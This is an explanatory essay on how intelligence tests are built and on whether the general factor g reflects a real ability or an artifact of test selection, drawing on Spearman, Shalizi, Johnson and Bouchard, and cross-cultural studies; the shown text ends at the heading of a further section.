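# Is general intelligence a real property or a product of how tests are designed?

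## How intelligence tests are built and four meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence is the idea that one broad ability, and not only many separate skills, underlies much of what a person can do mentally. Two observations make the idea attractive. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. People also learn to do things that none of their ancestors did, such as reading or flying an aircraft. Some researchers conclude that humans have a general intelligence and that a machine could have one too. Others think the generality comes from the tests, because test makers pick tests that agree with one another and tasks that humans can already do.

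To judge whether general intelligence is a real property or a product of test design, it helps to know how psychologists build intelligence tests and what the statistics from those tests mean. "General intelligence" also has at least four meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### From Binet's scale to modern batteries

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and psychiatrist Théodore Simon created the first widely used intelligence scale. France was setting up special classes for children who could not keep up at school, and someone had to decide which children belonged there. Doctors relied mostly on what parents told them, but parents had reasons to distort the truth. Some wanted to keep their child in the ordinary school, while others wanted the free board and lodging of an institution. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level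 of Subnormals*, proposed examining the child directly with a series of short tasks of increasing difficulty.

In the easiest task on the scale, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In a slightly harder task, he held out a piece of chocolate and a white wooden cube of about the same size to see whether the child could tell by sight which was food. The examination had to fit at least ten tasks into twenty minutes, which left about two minutes for each. That limit alone ruled out some promising tasks, such as giving a child five minutes to learn a passage by heart.

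Binet and Simon tried the tasks out in the primary schools of Paris, but they left out reading, writing and anything a child could pass by rote learning, because they wanted to separate natural intelligence from instruction. The tasks are therefore only partly the "school tasks" that people sometimes call them. Still, it is doubtful how far anyone can separate intelligence from instruction. The American revision of the scale asked children to name coins and the days of the week, which somebody has to teach them.

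The scale differed from its rivals because Binet and Simon developed it by trial and error, trying many tasks and discarding many of them. Binet had little patience with psychologists who devised tests from theory and never took them into a classroom. He did have his own theory that judgment matters most to intelligence, and that memory and sharp senses matter much less. He mentions a girl whose memory was far better than his but whose intelligence was severely impaired. This theory helped him think up tasks, but he and Simon decided which ones to keep by trying them out.

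The scale's makers kept a task if it met two conditions. The share of children who passed it had to rise steeply with age, and among children of the same age, those whom adults already considered bright had to pass more often than those considered dull. A task that nearly every child passes, or nearly every child fails, cannot meet either condition. The makers then assigned each remaining task to the age at which roughly two thirds to three quarters of ordinary children could do it.

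In 1916 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published a revision that made these rules much stricter. His team tested about 1,000 schoolchildren, all within two months of a birthday. Over three rounds, he moved tasks up and down the scale and changed the scoring until the average child of each age scored at exactly that age. Only 19 of the 54 tasks in the French scale of 1911 kept their places. The average child scores 100 because Terman adjusted the test to produce that result, so the number is not a finding about children.

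Terman also checked every task against the rest of the scale. He split the children of each age into three groups by their total score (an IQ below 90, from 90 to 109, and 110 or above) and compared how many in each group passed the task. If the top group did not pass it clearly more often than the bottom group, he considered the task a bad test of intelligence. For this reason he dropped one of the French tasks, which tested whether a child could resist a misleading suggestion about the length of lines, and two tasks that his own team had added. He thought that theoretical criticism could not count against a task that passed this check, however odd the task looked.

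Checking each task against the total shows only that the tasks tend to rank children similarly, and the total could still measure something other than intelligence. Terman therefore compared the scores with teachers' ratings of the same children and found a moderate match, a correlation of 0.48 on the scale explained below. After looking into the disagreements, he blamed the teachers, who he said had rated children against their classmates and forgotten that some of those classmates were two years younger. That explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for a test maker, because teachers' ratings are a weak check on a test if every disagreement is counted against the teachers.

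Makers of modern tests go through the same steps with better statistics. They write many more items than they need and give them to a trial sample. If a fraction *p* of the sample passes an item, the variance of the scores on it, which is the usual measure of how much people differ, is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when half the people pass and zero when everyone passes or everyone fails. An item with no variance cannot help to rank people, so the makers drop it. They also drop items that correlate weakly with the total score on the other items. Finally, they check the finished test against outcomes such as school results or job performance.

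An intelligence test is usually a battery, a set of different tests that the same people take. The best-known batteries for adults descend from one that the American psychologist David Wechsler published in 1939. They have ten or more parts, such as defining words, repeating strings of digits and copying patterns with coloured blocks. The publisher combines the results into one IQ score, scaled so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 15. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. An IQ score therefore shows how a person ranks against other people and doesn't measure how many things they can do.

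### Correlation, and what Spearman found

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. If a group of people take a vocabulary test and a puzzle test, we can calculate the correlation by first expressing each score as its distance from the group's average on that test, in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above average gets +1, and someone half a standard deviation below gets −0.5. We then multiply each person's two numbers together and average the products over the group. The correlation is 1 if everyone has the same number on both tests, 0 if knowing how someone did on one test doesn't help predict how they did on the other, and negative if people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

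At a correlation of 0.5, a person who is one standard deviation above average in vocabulary will typically be half a standard deviation above average at puzzles. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, someone in the top half on one test has a two in three chance of being in the top half on the other, so the tendency is real but has many exceptions.

Calculating a correlation involves subtracting the group's average from each score, so the result contains no information about how well the group performs overall. If every member improved by the same amount, the correlations would not change. Something somewhat similar has happened in many countries, where raw scores on IQ tests rose by about three IQ points a decade from the early twentieth century on. Correlations between tests don't measure this rise, which psychologists call the Flynn effect.

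The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to make a theory out of such correlations. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, wanted to know whether the simple sensory tests of the psychological laboratory had anything to do with intelligence in ordinary life. His most important data came from a preparatory school for boys. He had the boys' examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age. He had tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. And he had a ranking of the boys' musical ability. To keep musical practice roughly equal he set aside the boys who took no music lessons, which left 22 out of 33. The correlations came out like this:

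| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek also tended to be good at telling two nearly identical tones apart, a skill that Latin lessons don't teach. Psychologists now call this pattern, in which all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another, the positive manifold. Researchers have since found it in many other batteries. The exceptions mostly involve samples that are very small or already selected for ability, or tests that are unreliable or far too easy or too hard for the people taking them.

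Spearman also noticed a pattern he called a hierarchy. Classics has the highest correlations with the other subjects, French comes next, and music and pitch come last, and this order is almost the same in every column of the table. A single hidden quantity would produce this pattern. Suppose each subject depends partly on a common factor and partly on something specific to that subject, and call a subject's correlation with the common factor its loading. Then the correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. A later factor analysis of his table gives loadings of about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music. Together, the loadings for all six subjects reproduce the table's fifteen correlations fairly well. The product for classics and French is 0.84, and Spearman observed 0.83. For mathematics and music, the product is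 about 0.48 and the observed correlation is 0.51. The fit is worse for mathematics and pitch, where the product is 0.50 and the observed correlation is 0.45.

Spearman then went further, with a shakier argument. Errors of measurement weaken correlations, so he devised a correction that divides the observed correlation between two things by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. In a village school, he had tested how well children could discriminate pitch, brightness and weight, and had collected three rankings of their intelligence. On average, the sensory tests correlated with the intelligence rankings at 0.38. The sensory tests correlated with one another at 0.25, and the intelligence rankings with one another at 0.55. He treated these last two figures as reliabilities, divided 0.38 by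 √(0.55 × 0.25), and got just over 1. He concluded that what the senses have in common is identical to what the different kinds of intelligence have in common.

To persuade doubters that the arithmetic was sound, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because both missed a lot. The correction raised the correlation to 1.00, as it should have, since both were aiming at the same bands.

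The correction is legitimate and psychologists still use it, but the conclusion was much too strong for the data. No true correlation can exceed 1, so a corrected value above 1 reflects chance error in the inputs. With 22 boys, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so some of the hierarchy's neatness must be luck. Spearman also found a counterexample. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the corrected correlation was only 0.86, which means that each pair shared something the other lacked. He treated this as a special case that arises when subjects closely resemble each other. People often forget that he hedged his general law by attributing the correlations to one common function "(or group of Functions)".

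Other researchers of the time had looked for the same connection and reported little or nothing. Seashore had declared that pitch discrimination had no functional relation to general mental ability, but Spearman recalculated from Seashore's own table and found a correlation of 0.24. A study of more than a thousand schoolchildren, which its author had presented as showing a conspicuous link between reaction time and brightness, yielded a correlation of only 0.19. Wissler, who tested students at Columbia University, found no appreciable correlations. The 1904 finding that the correlations are positive has held up, but their size depends a good deal on what one measures, how well, and in whom.

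### What the general factor is, in numbers

The general factor, which psychologists write as *g*, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the positive correlations among the tests in a battery.

Take four tests, and suppose that every pair correlates at 0.5. Written out as a square table, the correlations look like this, with ones on the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself:

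| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Scale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. The four tests together then have a total variance of 4. Now look for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of that variance as possible, under the rule that the squares of the weights must add up to 1 (without some such rule one could inflate the variance just by using bigger weights). Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and they call its variance the first eigenvalue of the table. Here all four tests are in the same position, so the best weights are equal, at one half each. The eigenvalue is what any one row of the table adds up to:

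1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

The first component accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%. The other three account for 0.5 each. If the four tests were uncorrelated, every component would have a variance of 1 and the first would account for 25%, so the correlations add 37.5 percentage points to its share.

For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the same reasoning gives a share of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which approaches *r* as more tests are added. The 62.5% is therefore partly an effect of having only four tests, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Factor analysis, a closely related method, tries to exclude that specific variance. In the example, it would give every test a loading of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and would attribute 50% of the variance to the general factor.

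In test batteries given to people, the general factor, *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores, more often below 50% than above it. In one Scottish sample that took an eleven-part Wechsler battery, correlations between subtests ranged from 0.14, between repeating digits and assembling cut-up figures, to 0.72, between vocabulary and general information. The subtests' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.48 for a speeded copying task to 0.83 for vocabulary. The average of the eleven squared loadings is *g*'s share of the variance, which was 48% in this sample.

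The 48% is a share of the differences between people in that sample. It does not show how much *g* contributes when somebody solves a puzzle, and it does not identify anything in the brain. The general factor summarizes a table of correlations, and several quite different causes could produce the same table.

### General, broad and narrow abilities

One factor is not enough to reproduce the correlations in a large battery. In the Scottish sample, copying patterns with blocks has a loading of 0.70 on *g*, and assembling cut-up figures has a loading of 0.56. If the two tasks had only *g* in common, they should correlate at about 0.39, but they correlate at 0.58. Both require the test taker to handle shapes, and people evidently differ in how well they do that even when they have the same level of *g*. The Latin and French exercises of 1904 were an early example of this kind of extra correlation.

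Psychologists argued for decades over how to describe these extra clusters. In 1938, Louis Thurstone proposed that there were about seven separate primary abilities and no general one, but he later accepted that the primary abilities correlate, which allowed for a general factor. Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, for reasoning about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, for what a person has already learned.

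Most psychologists now use a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering digits. The most widely used version has about seventy of these. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly with each other form around ten broad abilities, such as visual-spatial reasoning, processing speed and the two kinds that Cattell named. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, and *g*, at the top, summarises those correlations. Some theorists in Cattell's tradition accept the lower two levels but leave out *g*. They work from much the same correlations as other psychologists, so the disagreement is over whether *g* corresponds to anything real.

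### Four meanings

So far "general intelligence" has meant *g*, a property of a population that describes how its members differ. A person can be high or low on *g* compared with other people, but it makes no sense to ask how much *g* they would have if there were nobody to compare them with.

In everyday speech, "general intelligence" more often means breadth, the range of tasks a person or system can perform. Breadth is a property of an individual, so it could be measured even if only one person were alive, by checking which tasks on a list that person can do. AI researchers usually mean breadth when they call a system general because it does well on most of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The difficulty is that the result depends on who chooses the tasks.

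General learning capacity is the ability to learn many kinds of task, including tasks that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. Most people would credit a newborn baby with a great deal of it, though the baby has almost no breadth. A program with ten thousand hand-written routines and no way to add another has breadth but cannot learn. An ordinary IQ test gives only indirect information about learning capacity, because the examiner watches what a person can do in an hour or so without teaching them anything.

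Universal intelligence, the most demanding of the four meanings, is performance across all computable environments, which are all the situations a computer program could generate. The great majority of these would look like noise to a person, so a creature could master everything humans have cared about and still do badly by this standard.

A thought experiment separates *g* from the other meanings of "general intelligence". If a population consisted of clones who had lived identical lives and were mentally the same in every respect, they would all get the same scores on a battery of tests. Every test would have zero variance, so there would be nothing to correlate and no *g*. Random day-to-day error would make the scores vary, but the errors on one test would be unrelated to those on another, so the correlations would hover around zero and there would still be no *g*. Yet each clone could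 still hold a conversation, cook a meal and do long division, and could still learn to drive or to speak Portuguese.

The change can also be gradual. Suppose that in the four-test example, half the variance of each test comes from a shared ability and half from something specific to that test. The correlations are then 0.5, and the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance. If we study only people who are more alike in the shared ability, so that its variance is halved, the correlations fall to one third and the first component to 50%. If the shared ability doesn't vary at all, the first component falls to 25%, the same as for unrelated tests. These figures change with the group studied, even though no individual's ability changes. This may partly explain why Wissler found so little correlation at Columbia, since a university has already selected its students for ability.

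A population can also have a large *g* when its members have hardly any breadth. Suppose we score a thousand pocket calculators, some with fresh batteries and some with nearly dead ones, on addition, multiplication, percentages and square roots. Those with dying batteries will do badly on all four and the rest will do well, so the scores will correlate strongly. The result is a large general factor, even though the calculators can do only these four things and cannot learn.

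*g* may still be relevant to the other meanings of general intelligence. If people use a common mechanism for many different tasks, and it works better in some people than in others, a general factor will result. So *g* could be a clue to a mechanism that also explains breadth or learning. But the common cause may be something as trivial as the battery in the calculator example. The mechanism could also exist without producing *g* if, like the clones, people didn't differ in how well it worked.

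### Two arguments against generality

Each of the main objections to general intelligence starts from a step in making a test. Test makers drop items that do not correlate with the rest, which is the basis of the correlation argument. They also drop items that everybody fails, which is the basis of the range argument.

According to the correlation argument, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi has made in detail, test makers keep tests that correlate with their existing ones and discard the rest. The positive manifold and the general factor that summarises it would then result from this selection, and would not be evidence that a common ability underlies performance on different tests.

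The AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun have made versions of the range argument. In this argument, test makers include only tasks that at least some humans can do, so humans would look general on every such battery even if they could handle only a small part of all possible tasks.

Even if the correlation argument succeeds completely, it counts only against *g*, not against breadth or learning capacity, for the same reason that the clones lose nothing when their *g* disappears. The argument also depends on the tests having gone through that kind of selection, but the boys' school had chosen classics, French, English and mathematics for its own purposes, long before anyone computed a correlation between them.

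The range argument challenges the case for human breadth, specifically the inference from "humans can do nearly everything on the list" to "humans can do nearly everything". If it is right, humans do not have universal intelligence. It has no bearing on *g*, because people could differ consistently across a set of tasks even if that set were a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Its bearing on general learning capacity is less clear. People do learn tasks that nobody selected with human abilities in mind, but a list of what humans have learned can only include things within human reach. Settling the question would require looking at tasks that people tried and failed to learn.

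## The argument that tests agree because they were chosen to agree

The best-known version of the correlation argument is Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Much of the essay is about what causes the correlations between tests. The part about test design is shorter and comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Test makers accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates positively with the tests they already trust.
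2. When all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another, algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading.
3. The general factor therefore follows from the way people make intelligence tests, and finding it is no discovery.

Shalizi compares finding *g* to collecting big square numbers and then discovering that none of them is prime. He is right about the second premise, which is a theorem. The first premise, about what test makers have done and what selection can achieve, is much more doubtful.

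### Why positive correlations guarantee a general factor

With tests and weights scaled as in the earlier four-test example, the first principal component is the weighted sum that makes this variance as large as possible:

1 + 2 × (the sum of *wᵢ* × *wⱼ* × *rᵢⱼ* over all pairs of tests)

where *wᵢ* and *wⱼ* are the weights of the two tests in a pair and *rᵢⱼ* is their correlation. The 1 at the front never changes, because the squares of the weights must add up to 1, so only the pairs matter. If every correlation is positive, a pair adds to the variance when its two weights have the same sign and subtracts from it when they have opposite signs. Any set of weights with mixed signs can therefore be improved by making all the weights positive and leaving their sizes alone.

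If two tests each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3, their sum, with each score weighted by about 0.71, has a variance of 1.3. If one of the weights is negative, the variance is 0.7. With a correlation of only 0.01, the variances are 1.01 and 0.99, so two positive weights still give the larger variance.

None of the best weights can be zero either. A test with no weight would still correlate positively with the sum of the others, so giving it a little weight would raise the variance. Only the first component can have all positive weights, because each later one must be uncorrelated with it, which requires some negative weights. The general result, which holds for any square table of positive numbers, is called the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Shalizi also cites Wim Krijnen's 2004 proof that, in the hierarchical models most psychologists now use, one can always find a single factor at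 the top if all the correlations between tests are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the leading factor will be, but Shalizi argues that a large one is nearly as easy to get. He filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1, then analysed simulated scores for 1,000 people. In the first table, a single factor accounted for 56% of the variance. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, as a test maker might, the share rose to 68%. Across a thousand random tables the average share was 47%, and it fell to 29% when he allowed only correlations between 0 and 0.5. The leading factor in real test batteries often accounts for no more of the variance than the factors from these random tables.

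These results are correct, but the simulation assumes the positive correlations that need explaining. The correlations in his first table are random numbers between 0 and 1 and average 0.46, whereas unrelated abilities would give correlations close to zero. So the simulation shows that strong positive correlations produce a strong general factor, but it doesn't explain why real tests correlate positively.

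### What selection can and cannot do

Choosing tests that agree cannot make unrelated abilities correlate. Scores on two unrelated abilities do correlate slightly in any sample, but only by chance. With *n* people, these chance correlations scatter around zero with a standard error of about 1/√*n*, or 0.03 for 1,000 people. Suppose a test maker gives 1,000 people 100 tests of 100 unrelated abilities and searches the 4,950 pairs for the highest correlation. It will be around 0.12, far below the 0.5 that real subtests often reach, and it would disappear when the test maker tried the same pair on new people.

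Choosing tests because they correlate can make a general ability appear where none exists. Suppose people have ten unrelated abilities, and psychologists have written ten tests of each. Two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.5, and tests of different abilities don't correlate at all. A test maker who starts with a vocabulary test and keeps only the tests that correlate with it will finish with ten verbal tests. The first component of that battery accounts for 55% of the variance. He could publish it in good faith as a test of general intelligence, although nobody in this example has such an ability. The correlations are real, but they come from the tests' shared verbal content.

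The correlation argument works only if test makers selected tests in this second way. If they did, the tests in a battery should resemble one another, and a test maker who started from a different ability should end up with a different factor. There should also be many discarded tests that require a lot of thought but have a correlation of about zero with the accepted ones.

There is little sign that test makers collected tests with the same content. Wechsler's battery, for example, mixes words, digits and block patterns. Shalizi himself concedes that almost any battery of tests of mental abilities, skills and knowledge will yield positive correlations, especially if nobody has had special training for one of the tests. If so, the way test makers select tests does not explain why the correlations are positive. His case against *g* would then have to rest on his other argument, which uses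 a model by Godfrey Thomson, that many independent causes could produce the same correlations.

### Whether separately built batteries find the same *g*

Some of the sharpest doubts about *g* came from psychometricians. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn argued against general intelligence mainly because they believed that different test batteries would yield different general factors, as Johnson and Bouchard (2005) recount. If *g* only reflected the tests a psychologist had chosen, a different selection should produce a different *g*.

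Agreement between *g* scores calculated from the same set of tests is a poor test of this argument. In 1991 Malcolm Ree and James Earles calculated people's *g* scores from one set of tests by several methods of factor analysis, and the results correlated at between 0.93 and 0.999. They noted that this had to happen. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests will agree closely if all the weights are positive, and that the agreement approaches perfection as the number of tests grows. For example, if four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and one psychologist weights them 4, 3, 2 and 1 while another weights them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two totals still correlate at 0.92.

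For this reason, *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) instead compared batteries that contained different tests. Its data came from 436 adults aged 18 to 79 who had taken 42 tests from three batteries in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which brought separated twins and their relatives and spouses to a week of assessments. The Comprehensive Ability Battery, which Cattell helped to write, emphasises inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge. The Hawaii Battery emphasises non-verbal reasoning and visualising patterns. Wechsler's adult scale is more balanced and mostly uses free responses, while the other two rely on multiple choice.

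Johnson and colleagues fitted a separate hierarchy to each battery, with a general factor at the top, and estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one *g* for all three batteries fitted about as well as a model with three.

Wilks's theorem doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose that the tests within each of two batteries correlate at 0.4. The batteries' general factors correlate perfectly if tests from different batteries also correlate at 0.4, but only at 0.5 if those tests correlate at 0.2. In the imaginary world of ten unrelated abilities, the general factors of a verbal and a spatial battery would be uncorrelated.

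There are two reasons to discount the near-perfect correlations somewhat. First, they are correlations between factors from which the model has removed measurement error and everything specific to single tests, so people's actual total scores on the batteries agree less well. Second, the batteries include some of the same kinds of test. All three have a vocabulary test and two have a test of memory for digits, though the items differ.

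Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the comparison with a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a somewhat narrow range of ability. The seamen took five batteries, which had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Seven of the ten correlations between the general factors were 0.95 or higher. The other three, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four similar sets of pattern puzzles. A battery with one kind of content did produce a somewhat different factor, as we would expect if selecting tests for shared content affects the result, but that factor still overlapped heavily with the others. The pattern seems to hold for children too. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests*, also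 found strong correlations between the general factors of six children's tests, in samples of 83 to 200.

In reply, Shalizi guesses that nobody could now get a test accepted as an intelligence test if it didn't correlate well with Wechsler's. If three teams all follow that rule, their batteries will agree, but only because they copied the same model. This argument has some force against the Minnesota result but less against the Dutch one, because a test of dexterity is an odd choice if the aim is to match Wechsler. Tests from other traditions also tend to correlate with intelligence tests. Among 584 job applicants to Dutch railway and bus companies, *g* scores correlated with tests of attention and motor control at 0.39 on average and never below 0.14.

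### How much *g* shifts with the choice of tests

A general factor can be much the same across large batteries and still vary across small ones. In 1987 Robert Thorndike took 17 tests from a US Army Air Forces battery and put each of them in turn into six different batteries of eight tests. A test with a high loading on the general factor in one battery usually had a high loading in the others, and the median correlation between the sets of loadings was above 0.8. The lowest correlation was 0.52, so a test's loading did depend partly on the other tests in the battery.

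In *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009) did this more systematically with 1,409 Americans aged 20 to 39 who had taken the Woodcock–Johnson battery. They chose seven "probe" tests, each from a different broad ability, and inserted them one at a time into randomly chosen batteries of eight, four or two other tests. In one probe, people had to find matching numbers quickly. Its loading on the general factor was 0.70 in a battery where half the other tests were also timed, and 0.45 in a battery with no other timed tests. The loading of a verbal comprehension probe rose from 0.79 in the first battery to 0.93 in the second. In the smallest batteries, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.94.

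Test selection caused these large swings, but they largely cancelled out when Floyd and colleagues averaged over thirty random batteries. Leaving out principal components, which inflate loadings, they got a dependability of 0.99, where 1 means that a loading depends only on the test itself. But a psychologist with a single short battery has no such average to rely on.

In his master's thesis, *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, Major (2010) repeated the exercise on the Minnesota twin data but concluded that small batteries estimate *g* too poorly for theoretical research. An article of the same name by Major, Johnson and Bouchard followed in 2011. More than two fifths of the tests in the earlier batteries measured verbal knowledge, reading or writing, which helps explain why verbal comprehension came out so high, whereas the Minnesota tests were more varied. In the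 smallest batteries, the loading of copying patterns with blocks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The first component of a small battery correlated with a *g* score based on all 42 tests at an average of 0.93 with nine tests, 0.89 with five and 0.81 with three. These correlations are inflated, because the tests in each small battery were also among the 42.

The measured *g* behaves like an average from a sample of tests. A few tests give a rough and lopsided estimate, and adding more varied tests brings it closer to a stable value. If each battery's factor came only from the common content its maker had picked, estimates from different batteries would not converge on a single value.

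Psychologists still disagree about what that value represents. Many regard reasoning with abstract patterns as the purest measure of *g*, especially as tested by Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out which figure completes a pattern. But in the data of Johnson and colleagues, Raven's test had a loading of 0.67, well below the three vocabulary tests at 0.81 or 0.82, though they gave it in an unusual format. When psychologists group tests into broad abilities, the order reverses, and fluid reasoning becomes almost impossible to tell apart from *g*. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, propose that two different general factors explain this, one at the level of single tests and another at the level of broad abilities. Their proposal is speculative, but it means that a correlation of 1.00 between two general factors may not settle whether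 *g* is one thing.

### Batteries built to keep abilities apart

Psychologists who wanted to find independent abilities had good reason to keep tests that did not correlate. Their batteries are therefore a harder test of the selection argument than batteries built by *g*'s supporters.

In 1938 Thurstone claimed that there was no general ability, based on 56 tests he gave to 240 students in Chicago. His method at the time required the factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have shown a general factor among them however the students scored. The students were also a selected group, which would have weakened the correlations between their test scores. He later worked with Thelma Thurstone on purer tests of each ability. When they gave 60 tests to 710 Chicago schoolchildren and allowed the factors to correlate, the factors did correlate, and Thurstone accepted a general factor above them.

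The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner has argued since 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones. He didn't build a battery of tests for them, but in 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon assembled one from his descriptions, with two tests for each of eight intelligences, and gave it to 200 adults. They found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests had substantial loadings on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests generally had lower ones. Gardner objected that such tests all draw on language and logic, even when they are meant to measure something else. This is a fair objection to the interpersonal test, for example, since someone who answers questions about people well can still be bad at dealing with them. But it also makes the theory hard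 to test, because the same objection could be made to nearly any short test with right answers.

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford produced the best numbers for the other side. He divided intellect into 120 abilities, later more, by combining five mental operations, four kinds of content and six kinds of product, and his group spent years writing tests for these abilities. He reported that nearly a fifth of the many thousands of correlations between the tests lay between −0.10 and 0.10, and took this as proof that the positive manifold was not universal.

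Critics replied that many of his subjects were military personnel who had already passed selection tests, and that many of the tests were short and unreliable. Selection and unreliability can both hide a correlation. In one of Shalizi's artificial data sets, two variables correlate at 0.24 across all 1,000 imaginary people, but at only 0.02 among those who score above 120 on one of them. Similarly, if two abilities correlate at 0.3 and each test has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.15. In a sample of 200, it will fall below 0.10 by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

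Guilford's figure is also much too low for his own theory. If the abilities were independent, half of the correlations would be negative, and in a sample of 200 about 84% would lie between −0.10 and 0.10. He found under a fifth in that range. Some of his tests may well have been unrelated, but most had something in common even though his group was trying to avoid it.

### Samples from outside the West

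If *g* were a product of Western schooling and testing habits, it should be weakest where people have had least of both. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, searched for existing test data from non-Western countries that had not industrialised, and ran factor analyses on whatever they found. Russell Warne gives the results in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an article for RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests. The data covered 50,103 people in 97 samples from 31 countries. The first analysis indicated a single factor in 71 samples and several factors in the other 26. When Warne and Burningham analysed those several factors in turn, 23 of the 26 samples produced a general factor, which brought the total to 94 of the 97.

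The headline figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second round of analysis is mathematically bound to find a general factor whenever the first-round factors all correlate positively. The 23 samples therefore show little beyond positive correlations. The 71 are better evidence, since the statistical rules for choosing the number of factors could have led to two or three. Warne also reports that *g* was about as strong in these samples as in Western ones, which no theorem guarantees. He and Burningham add, in a passage reproduced on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), that their study cannot be used to compare levels of ability between societies.

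In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, Pluck and Cerone (2021) gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador and found that all 55 correlations between the tests were positive. If the abilities were unrelated, each correlation would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the odds against all 55 being positive would be more than a million billion to one.

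Still, psychologists who work in poorer countries often use Western tests or adapt them, so any selection that shaped the original tests can also affect these results. The samples do rule out the idea that the correlations exist only in the populations on which test makers first tried their tests.

### What the choice of tests still decides

Recognising faces may be the best example of a mental ability that has little to do with *g*. Some people of ordinary intelligence have never been able to recognise faces, even those of their own family. Several early studies found almost no correlation between intelligence and a test in which people learn six faces and then pick them out of line-ups. Later work suggests a modest correlation. In 2016, Gilles Gignac and colleagues compared memory for faces with a general factor from several other tests and estimated the correlation at about a third, which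 leaves nearly nine tenths of the differences in face memory unexplained by *g*. Most intelligence tests leave out face recognition, and none would lose much by doing so.

Omissions like this change the size of *g*. If ten tests correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55% of the variance. Adding ten more that correlate at only 0.1 with each other and with the original ten lowers that share to 29%. All twenty tests still load positively on the first component, at about 0.73 for the old ones and 0.19 for the new. A psychologist who then drops the weak tests gets 55% again. The correlation argument is therefore right that selection can't explain why the correlations are positive, but selection can roughly double how dominant the general factor appears.

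Researchers can also end up with tests that agree, without looking at any correlations, by leaving out tests they don't consider "cognitive." When Visser and her colleagues found low loadings for the bodily and musical tests, they explained that these tests depended partly on non-cognitive abilities. Johnson and colleagues left a test of aesthetic judgment out of their analysis because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. The study had already skipped tests of hearing, drawing, aiming and originality from the same battery for lack of time. These decisions are reasonable, but if psychologists decide that an ability isn't cognitive because it correlates weakly with the others, no evidence could disprove the claim that all cognitive abilities correlate.

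The tests in these studies also share a format. In nearly all of them, a person sits down, listens to instructions and tries to do well at a short task set by a stranger. In the Minnesota study, people who needed extra time to understand the instructions and move from test to test also tended to score lower on the tests they finished. Understanding instructions may be part of intelligence, but every test requires it because of how psychologists give tests, and changing the subject matter doesn't remove that requirement.

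Arthur Jensen, for decades the best-known defender of *g*, admitted a related limit in a 1994 paper with Li-Jen Weng that Floyd and colleagues quote. Jensen and Weng wrote that no set of tests perfectly samples all possible mental tests. They treated this as a kind of sampling error, like the error in an opinion poll. But a bigger poll is more accurate only if everyone had a chance of being polled. People wrote all of these batteries for other people to take, so they could not include tasks nobody had thought of and had no use for tasks nobody could do.

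## What could cause the correlations, and whether g would then be real

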